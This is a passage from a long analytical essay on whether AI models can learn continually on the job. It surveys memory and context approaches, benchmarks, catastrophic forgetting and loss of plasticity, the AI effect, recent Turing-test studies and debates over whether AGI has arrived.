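A model doesn't have to read its whole history every time. Besides keeping notes, it can use software that stores its experience outside the context window and retrieves the few items that look most relevant to each new request. It can also use compaction, which replaces old parts of a session with a summary, as Claude Code does. *You don't need long context* found that frequent compaction reduced leading models' accuracy slightly or not at all on a broad range of long tasks. A summary one tenth as long as the original would fit six months of work into an existing window.

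Nathan Lambert expects continual learning to come from systems that give models "more context and more horsepower". Products would collect a person's chats and documents, along with records of what had worked, and several models would search all of this before answering. In his Interconnects essay, he argued that Patel was wrong to want models to learn the way people do, and noted that aircraft designers no longer try to build a bird. In 2025 he predicted better handling of context in 2026 and learning that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. He conceded that current language models are hopeless at continual learning without such memory features, and that this kind of learning might not be enough for what many in the industry call superintelligence.

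The best evidence for Lambert is that results can change a lot when only the software around the model changes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives AI agents 120 simulated jobs, such as maintaining the design of a computer chip. Each job has five assignments that build on one another, and an agent has to pass one to reach the next. The weights stay frozen, but the agents keep their notes and the procedures they develop. It tested six models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With feedback and one chance to revise, the models completed an average of 28 percent of the assignments in Hermes-Agent and 17 percent in OpenClaw, and all six did better in Hermes-Agent. The two programs differ in more than memory, so this is clearer evidence for "systems" than for "memory".

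Opus 5 in Claude Code got the highest score in the exam, passing 47.7 percent of the assignments and finishing all five in only 28 of the 120 jobs. That count is less damning than it looks, because an agent with a 75 percent chance of passing each assignment would finish all five only about 24 percent of the time, even if it learned nothing along the way. Measuring what the agents had learned would require a run with their memories wiped, which the exam didn't include.

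Programming is Amodei's strongest example, though Patel doubts that many other jobs come with such a complete written record. Patel also cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers working on projects they knew well felt more productive with AI but, by his account, got about 20 percent less done. The tools have improved a great deal since, and Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable. Still, even code, which records what the developers chose, often omits what they tried first and why they gave it up.

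A company could fill such gaps by recording meetings, messages and screens, but the record would be far longer than 40,000 tokens a day and mostly irrelevant. Lambert's solution to unwritten knowledge therefore makes the problem of long contexts worse.

### The saxophone lesson

In his saxophone comparison, Patel imagines a series of beginners who each read the notes left by earlier students, try to play for the first time, and then add their own. He says that however many students take a turn, no notes would let the next one play well at the first attempt. He expects the same of many skills that AI will need at work.

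He is surely right about the saxophone. But the example is persuasive largely because every student is a beginner, whereas a language model starting an office job has read about the work and often practised something like it. A closer comparison would be a band that hires a different professional saxophonist every night. Earlier players could leave notes that the drummer rushes the last chorus and that the singer likes a long introduction, and these would help the tenth player do better than the first. The notes would help him much less with matching the tone of the trumpet beside him.

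Notes work for whatever people can put into words. For judgements they can't explain, such as telling a tumour from a harmless mark on a scan, a model has to rely on saved examples, which again means combining many pieces of evidence. Video editing needs both kinds of knowledge. A note can hold the rule "cut any pause longer than two seconds", but probably not the judgement of which pause to keep because the guest is about to say something surprising.

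### Agents with and without their memories

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much frozen models learn from experience by running the same agent twice, once with its memory and once without. It covers six fields, including sales forecasting, poker and software.

In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The labels are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher the fewer it uses. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false. No amount of earlier training could have told it these details. Asawa and colleagues measure learning as the share of the possible improvement that memory delivers:

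gain = (score with memory − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 25 percent, because memory added 15 of the 60 points it was missing. The table shows the models' average gain over the six fields when they kept the full record in context and when they kept only their own notes.

| Model | Full record | Own notes |
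|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Frozen models learned from one question to the next, but the best of them achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. Two of the three learned less from notes than from the full record. Gemini learned slightly more from notes, but the difference is within the margin of error. These results seem to conflict with the finding that compaction barely reduces performance. One possible reason is that a model summarising a single long task can select what is relevant to that task, whereas a model taking notes for future tasks has to predict what will be useful.

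A more capable model didn't necessarily learn more. Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic's larger and usually stronger line, gained 19.5 percent with the full record, less than Sonnet 4.6. The margins of error overlap, so this isn't evidence that larger models learn less, but someone who expects scaling to solve continual learning would have hoped to see Opus clearly ahead.

In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk on the benchmark, Asawa (2026) described some of the mistakes. A model forecasting sales guessed too high, corrected itself and guessed too low, then returned to its first figure when it should have tried something in between. In a task about disease, a model with a notepad dismissed definitions it needed because it took them to be from a different study.

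On the software task, the best system did hardly any better with memory than without. Amodei's view predicts this, because a model that can read the code has less need to remember its earlier work on it. But we would see the same result if the model had failed to learn anything useful, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from the averages.

Asawa favours methods that change the weights. He suspects that researchers are committing the sunk cost fallacy by trying to add learning to models not designed for it. His benchmark can't confirm his view, because its first version tested no methods that change the weights. Its tasks are also short, with at most 90 steps in a series, so it provides little evidence of how models would cope with a six-month record.

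In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026), Qin, Deng and colleagues tested whether memory improves newer models' finished work or only speeds it up. They gave five agents series of related problems in machine learning and statistics, usually with half an hour per problem. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from earlier problems, and the other started afresh every time.

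After a quarter of the time, the copies with memory led those without it by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the half-hour deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still doing better with memory. The simplest explanation is that half an hour was long enough for a capable agent to reach a good solution without memory. In that case, memory might matter more on problems that take weeks.

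These results are noisy, and most rest on a single pair of runs. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6-Sol, its advantage on their efficiency measure varied by up to 7 points, more than the 6.1 points they report for that agent. The general pattern is more reliable, since all five agents found good solutions sooner with memory. An employer would pay for that, but Patel valued his editors because their finished work kept getting better, and by that standard these agents had learned little.

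### Byrnes and the missing textbook

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a more fundamental argument in March 2026. He accepts that a context window can hold new information, but doubts that it can hold the kind of new understanding that a person gains over twenty years in a profession or a game-playing program gains over a million games.

He asks us to imagine training a language model on text from which someone has removed every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. We then put the best textbooks on the subject into its context. Could the model answer hard questions that the books don't cover, and develop the field further? Byrnes predicts that it couldn't, for these reasons:

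1. The concepts of linear algebra depend on one another. A sentence about eigenvectors (directions that a matrix stretches without turning) is gibberish to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is.
2. A learner therefore has to build up the concepts in order.
3. A frozen network has to make sense of its context within one forward pass, a single run through its layers that produces the next token. The number of layers limits how many steps of understanding can follow one another.
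4. Writing more tokens doesn't remove the limit, because for each new token the same weights have to make sense of the textbook and the notes all over again.
5. So a textbook in the context can't teach the model a field that its training left out.

As a hypothetical example, if a network has 100 layers and needs ten of them to learn each new concept from the one before, it could learn a chain of ten concepts but not an eleventh, however many books were in its context window.

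A person with the same books changes as she reads. After a few weeks, she easily understands a page that once meant nothing to her, and she can use it to understand the next. Byrnes adds that sending her notebook back in time to herself as a beginner wouldn't save her much work. Patel makes the same point with the example of a saxophone lesson, but Byrnes's example is from mathematics, where one would expect written notes to help most.

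In an online discussion, another researcher objected to the fourth step. After a model reads a passage, its stored results remain available, and later tokens can draw on them much as they draw on the weights. But within the store, information can move only from lower layers to higher ones. What layer 50 computed about an earlier word is available to layer 51 for a later word, but never to layer 1. The model can get around this limit by writing down its conclusion, because the written words enter at the first layer and pass through all the others. It could work out what a matrix does, write an explanation that suits it, and start from that explanation next time. Reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations and to try another when one fails. The researcher admitted that current models are bad at this and that it might be very inefficient.

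Byrnes answered that the textbook is already full of good explanations, and that anything the model writes only makes it longer. He thinks no textbook could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a reader who has never encountered any of the underlying ideas.

The fourth step is too strong as a general rule. Models that write out their working solve problems that they can't solve in one pass, so writing does let them take more steps in a row. Byrnes's argument needs a difference between passing on a result and passing on a concept, and that difference is real. A model that reads "5 + 6 = 11" already knows what numbers are, whereas an explanation of a matrix works only if it connects to something in the weights. It often can, because a matrix is a table of numbers with rules for combining it with other tables, and a model that knows arithmetic could follow those rules without any deeper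 grasp. The model would be slow, like someone translating a foreign language with a dictionary, while changing the weights could turn the procedure into one quick step. The argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about efficiency than as a claim about what is possible.

Byrnes's argument also applies to fewer jobs than Patel's objection does. A video editor with a new employer doesn't have to learn anything as unfamiliar as linear algebra is to the model Byrnes imagines. The objector thought that even AI research might need little of this kind of learning, because its main fields are already well developed and in the training data. The argument matters most for Amodei's "country of geniuses", which would have to create new sciences and then build on them for years.

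### Models that have never heard of computers

Nobody has run Byrnes's experiment, but one project comes close. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They tested whether models trained on such text could learn to write Python from a few example programs in the context.

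The models could barely do so. Given 100 attempts at each problem, they solved some, but every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. It did this by copying the first function and changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, but is far from knowing how to program. Models with the same design that had trained on the modern web, which includes a lot of code, did far better.

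This is roughly what Byrnes would predict, but it is weak evidence for his view. The models were small by today's standards, and they were given a handful of examples, whereas Byrnes imagines whole textbooks. Their training text was also poor. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this only to 70 percent. The old-text models also improved slowly but steadily at Python as they grew. Similarly, written reasoning did not help small models but later greatly improved the results of large ones.

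Stronger models can learn some new material from context. *CL-bench* (2026), which is unrelated to Asawa's benchmark, tests learning from a single context, using rules and facts that experts wrote for the purpose or took from obscure fields. Without the accompanying text, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9 percent of a sample of the tasks, far fewer than with it, so the model must have been learning from what it read. However, these texts average only 10,400 tokens, far shorter than a textbook, and models still miss a lot in them. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5 percent of the requirements it examined to something in the task or its text, yet twelve methods for helping models use the material did little better than putting it all in the prompt.

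The mathematical proofs of 2026 are much more impressive, and they count against part of Byrnes's case. In March he cited a widespread view among mathematicians that language models weren't producing useful new concepts. Since then, models have solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, which takes long chains of new results that build on one another. But those models had learned the surrounding mathematics in training. Their proofs show how far a frozen model can extend a field it already knows, so they don't test Byrnes's prediction, which is about fields the model hasn't learned.

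A better test may be possible soon. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If that model could read a modern programming textbook and then write programs unlike any in the book, Byrnes would be wrong about what a model can learn in context. If it still wrote only one-line programs, the case for changing the weights would be much stronger.

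## What scale has done to catastrophic forgetting

If notes and long contexts aren't enough, models will have to change their weights while in use. Catastrophic forgetting is the oldest reason to doubt that this can work. Researchers have measured it in networks of many sizes, so it is a more direct test of the base-rate argument than common sense or mathematics. If continual learning resembles the earlier barriers, forgetting should shrink as models grow.

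### Why new learning overwrites old

Suppose a network with only two weights predicts the bill at a café. It multiplies the number of coffees by one weight and the number of cakes by the other, then adds the results. It first trains on receipts for one coffee and one cake, which cost 5 euros together, and arrives at weights of 2 and 3. Then it trains on receipts for a single coffee at 4 euros. The cake weight has no effect on these bills, so training leaves it at 3 and raises the coffee weight from 2 to 4. The network now predicts the new bills correctly, but it predicts 7 euros instead of 5 for a coffee and a cake.

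Weights of 4 and 1 would have fit all the receipts, so the network had room for both facts. Alternating between the two kinds of receipt during training would have found them, but training on the new receipts alone did not favor weights that preserved the old fact. If the old receipts had been for cakes alone, the two facts would have used different weights, and learning the new one would not have disrupted the old one.

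In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe this effect can be. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment. A small network learned 17 sums that involve adding one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it got them all right. Then it practised 17 sums that involve adding two. Its score on the first set fell to 20 percent within five rounds, 1 percent within ten and zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually.

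French's review already contained two hints that catastrophic forgetting might be less fundamental than it looked. Some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could relearn it very quickly, so part of the old knowledge must have survived. And when Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington used an early form of pre-training, first training a network on random samples from a well-structured subject, later lessons in that subject no longer interfered with earlier ones.

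### Forgetting in larger models

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, tested image networks pre-trained on about 14 million labelled pictures. Each network learned to tell apart five kinds of object, including airplanes and cats, and then five others, including frogs and ships. A network with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5 points of accuracy on the first five, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a point. Networks trained from random weights forgot more, and making them larger did not clearly help. In the larger pre-trained networks, the internal representations of different objects also overlapped less, so training on new objects had less to overwrite.

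Language models show a similar trend. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained models from the Pythia family on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured how much worse they became at predicting English text and computer code. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so an increase of *F* multiplies the geometric mean of that probability by *e*^−*F*.

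| Weights | Increase in error | Fall in probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 1.45 | 76% |
| 410 million | 0.66 | 49% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.47 | 38% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.11 | 10% |
| 12 billion | 0.10 | 10% |

The comparison overstates how much scale reduces forgetting, because all five models were trained on the same amount of Korean, which is much less per weight for a large model than for a small one. In longer runs with four times as much Korean, forgetting rose by 28 percent in the 6.9-billion-weight model and by 73 percent in the 12-billion-weight one. Han and colleagues conclude that size delays forgetting. Forgetting also depended on the new material. Models trained on mathematics or code instead of Korean forgot far less, and the 1.4-billion-weight model forgot slightly more than the 410-million-weight one.

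In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect of model size to spare capacity. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. If pre-training has used nearly all of that capacity, new information has to replace old. They took models of different sizes that predicted English equally well and taught them Spanish, and the larger ones forgot less. Among models of the same size, those pre-trained for longer forgot more.

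By this measure, a large model has plenty of room for what it would learn on a job. Six months of work comes to about 7 million tokens. Even if each token carried 5 bits of new information, storing that information at 2 bits per weight would take 17.5 million weights, less than a thousandth of a 27-billion-weight model. The difficulty, as with the café network, is getting training to use the spare room.

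Marek and colleagues found that the old remedy of mixing in earlier material reduces forgetting more than extra size does. This used to require a copy of the old training data, which is often huge or secret. A language model can generate a substitute, because it learned to produce text like its training data. Marek and colleagues had models generate such text, then penalised them for changing their predictions on it while they learned something new. This nearly eliminated forgetting when a Llama model with about a billion weights learned Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

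A fairly large model can still forget a lot if it doesn't revisit earlier material. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion weights dropped an average of 13.93 points on earlier tasks as it learned a series of new ones. Replaying a small amount of earlier material, with the model's own answers, reduced the drop to 0.65 points.

Other studies disagree about whether size helps. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights forgot substantially less than one with half a billion. But *CapTrack* (2026), which grouped models from several families by size, found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes earlier evidence that longer training can cancel the benefit of a larger network. One way to reconcile these results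 is that size helps noticeably when one model is at least ten times larger than another, but the training method and the new material matter more when the models are closer in size.

The most practical evidence comes from models that companies have released. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, examined almost 30 cases in which a developer had trained an existing model further. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the extra training and wrongly afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. This method can detect forgetting that an average score hides. A model that learns the name of one president and forgets another has the same average score as before.

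Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, well below what earlier research on continual learning had suggested, though it was worse for questions about culture. Larger models usually forgot somewhat less. But the developers of these models could choose their training data carefully and discard a bad run. A model that updated itself every night from one customer's work would need to avoid serious forgetting hundreds of times in a row, probably with much less supervision.

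### Practice and imitation

How a model learns also affects how much it forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model of 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, either by having it imitate written examples or by letting it practise through reinforcement learning (RL). At the same level of skill on the new task, the model trained with RL kept nearly all its earlier abilities, while the one that imitated examples lost many of them.

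They used a toy problem to find out why. A network is shown a handwritten digit and can answer with any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Suppose it is shown a 4 and already tends to answer "4". RL rewards that answer, so it changes the network little. Training the network to imitate examples might instead push it towards "0", which is equally correct, and so change its behaviour for no benefit.

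Shenfeld and colleagues measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

KL = Σ *p*(answer before) × log [ *p*(answer before) / *p*(answer after) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers to a question in the new task. It is zero if training changes nothing, and it grows as the model becomes less likely to give the answers it used to give most often. It accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in the toy problem and 71 percent in language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the toy examples to be as close as possible to what the network already did, imitation caused even less forgetting than RL. Staying close to the original model therefore protects old skills, and RL tends to do this by default.

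This result doesn't fit the simple view that larger models forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried imitation on models with 7 and 14 billion weights, and the trade-off between new and old skills was the same as at 3 billion. But the result does support Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that models could learn at work through ordinary RL. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) provides some further support from robotics. Its robot-control models forgot little when they learned one task after another through plain RL, but forgot heavily when imitation replaced RL.

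The advantage of RL may be smaller than these comparisons suggest. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found that people often choose training settings that maximise the score on the new task, regardless of the effect on older skills. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, they made each weight update smaller and based it on fewer examples. The model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 more points on its old ones. In another test, a well-tuned model trained to imitate examples did as well on the new task as one trained by RL, and lost essentially none of its older skills. Some of the forgetting reported in the research literature therefore comes from careless settings, and removing it did not require a larger model or a new kind of learning.

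### Networks that stop learning

A network can remember everything and still fail as a continual learner if it gradually loses the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained an image network on thousands of tasks of similar difficulty, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The network reached up to 88 percent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did no better than a linear network, a much simpler model. Forgetting doesn't explain the decline, because each test covered only the pair the network had just been trained on.

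Dohare and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, countered loss of plasticity by repeatedly resetting a tiny fraction of the network's least-used units to random values. Penalising large weights also worked on the image tasks. The networks then kept learning for thousands of tasks, so loss of plasticity in neural networks is avoidable. But the researchers couldn't afford to run such long experiments on large language models.

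Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, studied models with between 5 million and 314 million weights. Each model trained on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of a language at a time. After every full rotation, a copy of the model studied Vietnamese, which it had never seen, and the researchers measured how quickly its errors fell. All the models eventually became slower learners, with the smallest usually declining first. The point at which the decline began roughly followed a power law:

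tokens before decline = 5 billion × 0.000013 × (number of weights)^0.83

Because the exponent is less than one, a model ten times as large lasts only about seven times as long before declining. The formula predicts that decline begins after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Those figures extrapolate well beyond the largest model tested, and some of the smaller models didn't fit the line closely. But they agree with an earlier study that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite, in which billion-weight models became harder to train further after more than 2 trillion tokens.

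Whether this limit matters depends on how many people the model learns from. One person's work, at 40,000 tokens a day, would take more than 120,000 years to reach 1.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-weight model that learned from a million such people at once would reach its limit in about seven months. Pre-training also counts toward the limit, since the same decline appeared when smaller models trained on all eight languages mixed together. Marek and colleagues note that developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, far beyond the 1,800 at which the formula predicts trouble for a billion-weight model. The decline is gradual and was fairly small in these experiments, so a model past the limit would still learn, but less efficiently.

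### Lessons that don't yet build on one another

The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen thinks the field spent years on the wrong problems. In his May 2026 Infinite Faculty essay, *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, he points out that researchers mostly tested small networks (sometimes only a few layers deep) on long series of tasks. Modern language models go through several stages of training on very different material, and they wouldn't work if each stage wiped out what they had learned in the one before. Lampinen credits size, pre-training and fairly standard precautions with greatly reducing both forgetting and loss of plasticity, though he doesn't say they have eliminated either.

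He also argues that models retain much of the knowledge they appear to have forgotten. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which models learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text that lacked some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules deteriorated only after much longer training. The surviving representations make a lost skill easier to recover, but users still can't use it until someone restores it.

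Lampinen thinks the larger gap is that earlier learning does too little to help a model learn new things. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns another one faster, and the new concept may deepen her understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet he thinks they still learn an entirely new field less efficiently than that experience should allow. They can learn a task well in context, but nobody has a general method for getting them to use what they learned outside that context.

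The Vietnamese experiment gives a rough idea of how such transfer changes with model size. Before decline set in, further training on the other languages helped the models learn Vietnamese, reducing their error over the course of learning by about 0.5 percent in a model with 53 million weights and by more than 1.5 percent in the one with 314 million. The larger model's greater improvement supports the optimist's case. The gains are tiny, but they understate the total benefit because the comparison starts after each model has already trained on all eight languages once.

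Harmon and colleagues found larger benefits in the other direction, where new training improves old skills. Models that had learned to reason at length could answer many mathematics and logic questions they had previously got wrong. This is some evidence against Lampinen's pessimism, but they caution that such gains often come from better use of what a model already knows. A mathematician also progresses by learning new concepts that make the next ones easier to learn.

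Size may matter more for a model's ability to direct its own changes. In the November 2026 paper that Downes described, Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave four versions of the Qwen3.5 model tools to inspect, edit and test their own weights, but no training procedure. The version with 2 billion weights made no edit. Those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights, which broke them, and the 9-billion model's score on new mathematics problems fell from 47.5 percent to zero. The 27-billion model measured its own internal activity, tested its edits and discarded most of them. Its best edit raised its score by 6.6 points, to 63.8 percent, though it withdrew its changes in five of eight sessions. It improved mainly by finishing answers that had previously run past the length limit, so it hadn't learned any new mathematics. The study covered one family of models, with only a session or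 two at each smaller size, so it is an early sign that scale helps, and it concerns fixing a fault more than accumulating experience.

Catastrophic forgetting has followed much the same course as multi-step reasoning. Larger models forgot less once they were pre-trained, and modest changes in method removed much of the forgetting that remained. An optimist can fairly count it as a barrier that is giving way, though this has taken more than three decades and a carelessly trained model still forgets. Loss of plasticity fits the pattern less well, because larger size only delays it and the known remedies still need testing on large language models. Cumulative learning, which is closest to what Patel wants from an AI employee, hasn't followed the pattern so far. No one has shown that larger models get steadily better at turning months of experience into faster learning, and on Asawa's benchmark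 the larger Claude model gained no more from its experience than the smaller one.

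## Moving the goalposts, the AI effect and the opposite induction

Optimists expect that if a laboratory builds a model that keeps getting better at a job for six months, as Patel wants, critics will find something else it lacks. Critics did this after machines learned to play chess and hold a conversation. Patel also expects to be naming further gaps in 2030, and he doesn't regard that as cheating.

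### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up the effect by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

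Douglas Hofstadter popularized Tesler's remark as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Tesler later called a misquotation. Hofstadter's version is only about what people label AI, and it explains why hardly anyone calls a route planner AI any more. Tesler's version is about intelligence itself, and if people used the word that way, no machine could ever count as intelligent.

Some people come close to using "intelligence" to mean whatever machines cannot yet do. In *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, the writer mentions hearing many people say that their dog is more intelligent than ChatGPT. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes Hofstadter's explanation for such reactions. He argued that people protect humanity's special status by redefining real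 intelligence to exclude whatever machines have learned to do, which they then dismiss as merely mechanical.

People can have good reason, and not just pride, for changing their tests of intelligence, as Hofstadter's prediction about chess shows. In 1979 he predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, but it could do nothing except play chess. After that, the evidence no longer supported using chess as a test of general intelligence.

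### A machine passes the Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 a machine would play well enough that an average judge would choose correctly no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes of questions.

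Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, ran the game with 126 students and 158 people recruited online, and released their results in March 2025. Each judge had two chats open side by side for five minutes. The researchers gave the models two kinds of instructions, according to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026). One only explained that the model was taking part in a Turing test, while the other gave it a character to play, an introverted young person who knew a lot of internet slang.

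Playing this character, GPT-4.5 persuaded judges that it was the human in 73 percent of games, more often than the people it competed against did. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 did so in 56 percent, about as often as the real people. Without the character, the two models' rates fell to 36 and 38 percent. Judges still chose correctly less than 70 percent of the time, which met Turing's forecast about 25 years late.

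The journal version of the study, published in May 2026, added a longer game with 205 new participants. After 15 minutes, judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59 percent of games and LLaMa-3.1 in 56 percent. LLaMa's score was the same as in the short games, which suggests that judges hadn't simply needed more time.

Few people concluded that machines could now think. Scientific American observed that the result barely made the news. Ben Bergen himself said that the result "forces us to rethink what [the test] measures", and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems. Judges mostly made small talk and took typos, gaps in knowledge and informality as signs of a person.

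The scores of the weaker programs support his view. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed for human in 23 percent of the five-minute games, and GPT-4o in 21 percent. GPT-4o can write software, while ELIZA can't answer a factual question, so a test on which they score about the same is a poor measure of problem-solving.

Others were unwilling to call the result a pass. One reader of *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wanted a machine to succeed under stricter conditions first. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell had argued in *Science* in 2024 that fluent language, like skill at chess, doesn't prove general intelligence.

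### Telling evasion from honest revision

An optimist could call all of these reactions evasion. Three questions help to separate evasion from an honest change of mind:

1. Did the critic say beforehand that passing the old test would be enough?
2. Does the new test explain a failure that people have seen in practice?
3. Has the critic said what would count as passing the new test, and would they accept a pass?

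Critics who never thought the old test was enough haven't moved the goalposts. Mitchell made her objection before GPT-4.5 existed. Philosophers had also pointed out for decades that a machine could in principle pass the Turing test by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call such a machine intelligent. Critics who did think a test was enough, as Hofstadter did with chess, may be right to abandon it, but they should admit they were mistaken.

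The reader who asked for stricter conditions may have a fair point, but only if the conditions stay fixed. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor fixed theirs in 2002, when they bet on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Their terms call for two-hour interviews, so someone who asks for two hours today can point to a standard older than any large language model. If the reader asks only for a "longer" test, they can ask for more time whenever a machine passes.

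Money can also encourage people to agree on terms. Microsoft has special rights to OpenAI's technology that depend partly on whether OpenAI has reached AGI. Scientific American reports that, under an October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts must verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. The agreement leaves the experts to decide how to judge that claim.

### The argument that AGI is already here

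In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argue that current language models already meet any reasonable standard for general intelligence, in the sense that individual people have it. They think it unfair to require a machine to know everything or do every mental task, since no person can.

They sort the evidence into three tiers, as Erika Johnson explains in the university's account of the article. The lowest, which they call the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level work in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They argue that models had reached the first two tiers and that few people ever reach the third.

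Much of the article answers objections by comparing models to people. It compares the things models make up to people's false memories, and argues that models can be intelligent without bodies, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent. It also points out that the Oracle of Delphi, like a model, acted only when someone asked.

Their reply about learning matters most for Patel's complaint. Critics object that children learn from far fewer examples than models do. The reply, as quoted by a reader in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays just as well as a master who took one year. This is true of two people who have both finished learning chess. But an employer who needs someone to learn a new game would still prefer the faster learner, and Patel's complaint is about new jobs.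 Johnson's account also describes "instant learning" as an unfair demand that the industry makes of machines. Patel asks only that a model learn over six months, as his editors do.

Several replies criticised the definition. In a comment at Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, yet dismiss objections about bodies as biased towards humans. In *Turing cycles* (2026), a blogger complained that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and found the question itself more troublesome than their answer.

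Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse the optimists of moving the goalposts. They say AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and others later weakened it to mean high scores on tests or the ability to do a large share of paid work. A 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter supports their account of the history. It concerned an agent's ability to achieve its goals in a wide range of environments, which is closer to learning a new job than to passing an exam.

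A later result has weakened part of their case. They played down AI's solutions to some of Erdős's problems, arguing that the models mostly recombined known techniques and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. Neither explanation fits the exponent of matrix multiplication, which specialists had worked on for decades before AI settled it in November. Their objection that models depend on people to set tasks and check the results is harder to dismiss.

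In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) proposed a different requirement. He wrote that we know how language models work, because people built them to predict tokens, and that this mechanism explains their behaviour without appeal to intelligence. To establish AGI, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. Vannacci allows that AGI is possible in principle, but it is hard to see how any machine could meet this standard. Whatever a computer does follows from its program and its inputs, so better performance would never count as evidence.

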